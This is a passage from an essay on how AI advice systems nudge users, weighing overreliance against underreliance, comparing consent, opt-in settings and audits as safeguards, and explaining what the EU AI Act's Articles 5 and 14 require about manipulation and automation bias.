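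AI advice falls in between. Many answers are either right or wrong, and everyone would like users to accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. But most measures that reduce overreliance also increase underreliance to some extent, so someone has to decide how to trade one off against the other. An AI company may earn more when people trust its product and use it often. Warnings can work against this by making a product less pleasant to use, as colours marking doubtful facts did in one search tool.

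Companies also have reasons to prevent overreliance, since a serious error can lose them customers or get them sued. But a general disclaimer may seem the cheapest way to address both concerns, because it puts the risk on record and is easy for users to ignore.

Ganapini and colleagues propose software that would make the choice case by case. It would show the AI's answer first only when the AI is confident and has a better record than the user on similar problems. Otherwise, it would ask for the user's answer first, and then either show its own or offer to. Priorities such as accuracy, speed or helping users learn would be explicit, adjustable settings, but the proposal leaves open who would set them. In their example of an online shop, the software could add a product to the customer's basket, suggest an alternative to one she had picked, or ask whether she wanted to see alternatives. A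 shop that wants to sell more has a reason to prefer the first, even when another option would serve the customer better.

In *Power to Nudge*, Schmidt discusses the objection that governments which nudge gain power that citizens can't control. He answers that nudges should be transparent and under democratic control. He adds that such public nudges can limit the power of private companies, which already steer people without democratic control.

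### Consent, opt-in settings and audits

Asking for consent is the simplest safeguard, but ticking a box at sign-up is weak evidence that someone agrees to a particular nudge months later. Consent means even less at work, where employees may not feel able to refuse a system their employer chose.

An opt-in setting respects autonomy better, because people get the nudge only if they ask for it. But most people leave settings alone. If a setting reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points but only one user in ten turned it on, the average reduction across all users would be 2 points. The people who turned it on might also be the careful ones who needed it least. Asking everyone to choose when they first use the product would reach more people, but Sunstein points out that forcing people to choose when they don't want to can itself be paternalistic.

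An outside auditor with access to the right data can find problems that individual users can't see. She could check how often a warning appears on correct answers, whether people reject those answers as a result, and whether the company has quietly adjusted its warnings to increase use. But an audit can't supply the user's consent or determine how many opposing articles someone ought to read.

Different uses therefore call for different safeguards. For phishing warnings, where people agree on the goal, an audit of the error rates matters most. Search engines should let users opt in to features meant to counter confirmation bias. AI advice at work probably needs an audit, and the employer should also tell staff how the system steers them, since they often can't turn it off.

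### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with manipulation in Article 5 and with automation bias in Article 14.

Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For the ban to apply, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A similar ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

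The harm condition leaves most nudges outside the ban. An AI system that flashed subliminal reminders to brush your teeth would probably be legal under Article 5 because it does no significant harm, although Hausman and Welch object to such reminders because they bypass people's judgement. Showing an AI's answer first to take advantage of anchoring would usually be legal too. A chatbot that deceived someone into handing over their savings would be a much clearer breach. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

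Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or work as part of certain medical devices. An ordinary chatbot or spam filter usually falls outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

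Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement is closer to the independent second opinion that Berger and colleagues recommend than to a warning.

The original 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including Article 14. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Providers therefore can't tell from the 2024 text alone whether Article 14 already applies to them.

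The Act requires little that resembles a notice that AI can make mistakes. Article 13 requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy, but those instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and the person reading its advice may never see them. Article 50 requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but not to tell them how often it is wrong.

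### Being aware of a bias and being less biased

A provider could arguably meet Article 14's awareness requirement with a training session and an on-screen reminder. A regulator might reply that the article also requires effective oversight, but it doesn't limit how often overseers may accept wrong advice or prescribe a test.

People can know about a problem and still make the mistake. In the experiment by Vicente and Matute, students who were not told the AI's error rate later estimated it fairly accurately, but they had still followed its wrong recommendations more often than students who were told.

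To show that a measure reduces automation bias, a provider would have to compare overseers who get it with similar overseers who don't, on cases where the right answer is known. The AI's advice needs to be right in some of these cases and wrong in others, and the comparison should run for months during ordinary work. A hospital could run such a comparison by slipping old scans with confirmed diagnoses into the radiologists' normal queue, much as employers send staff simulated phishing emails.
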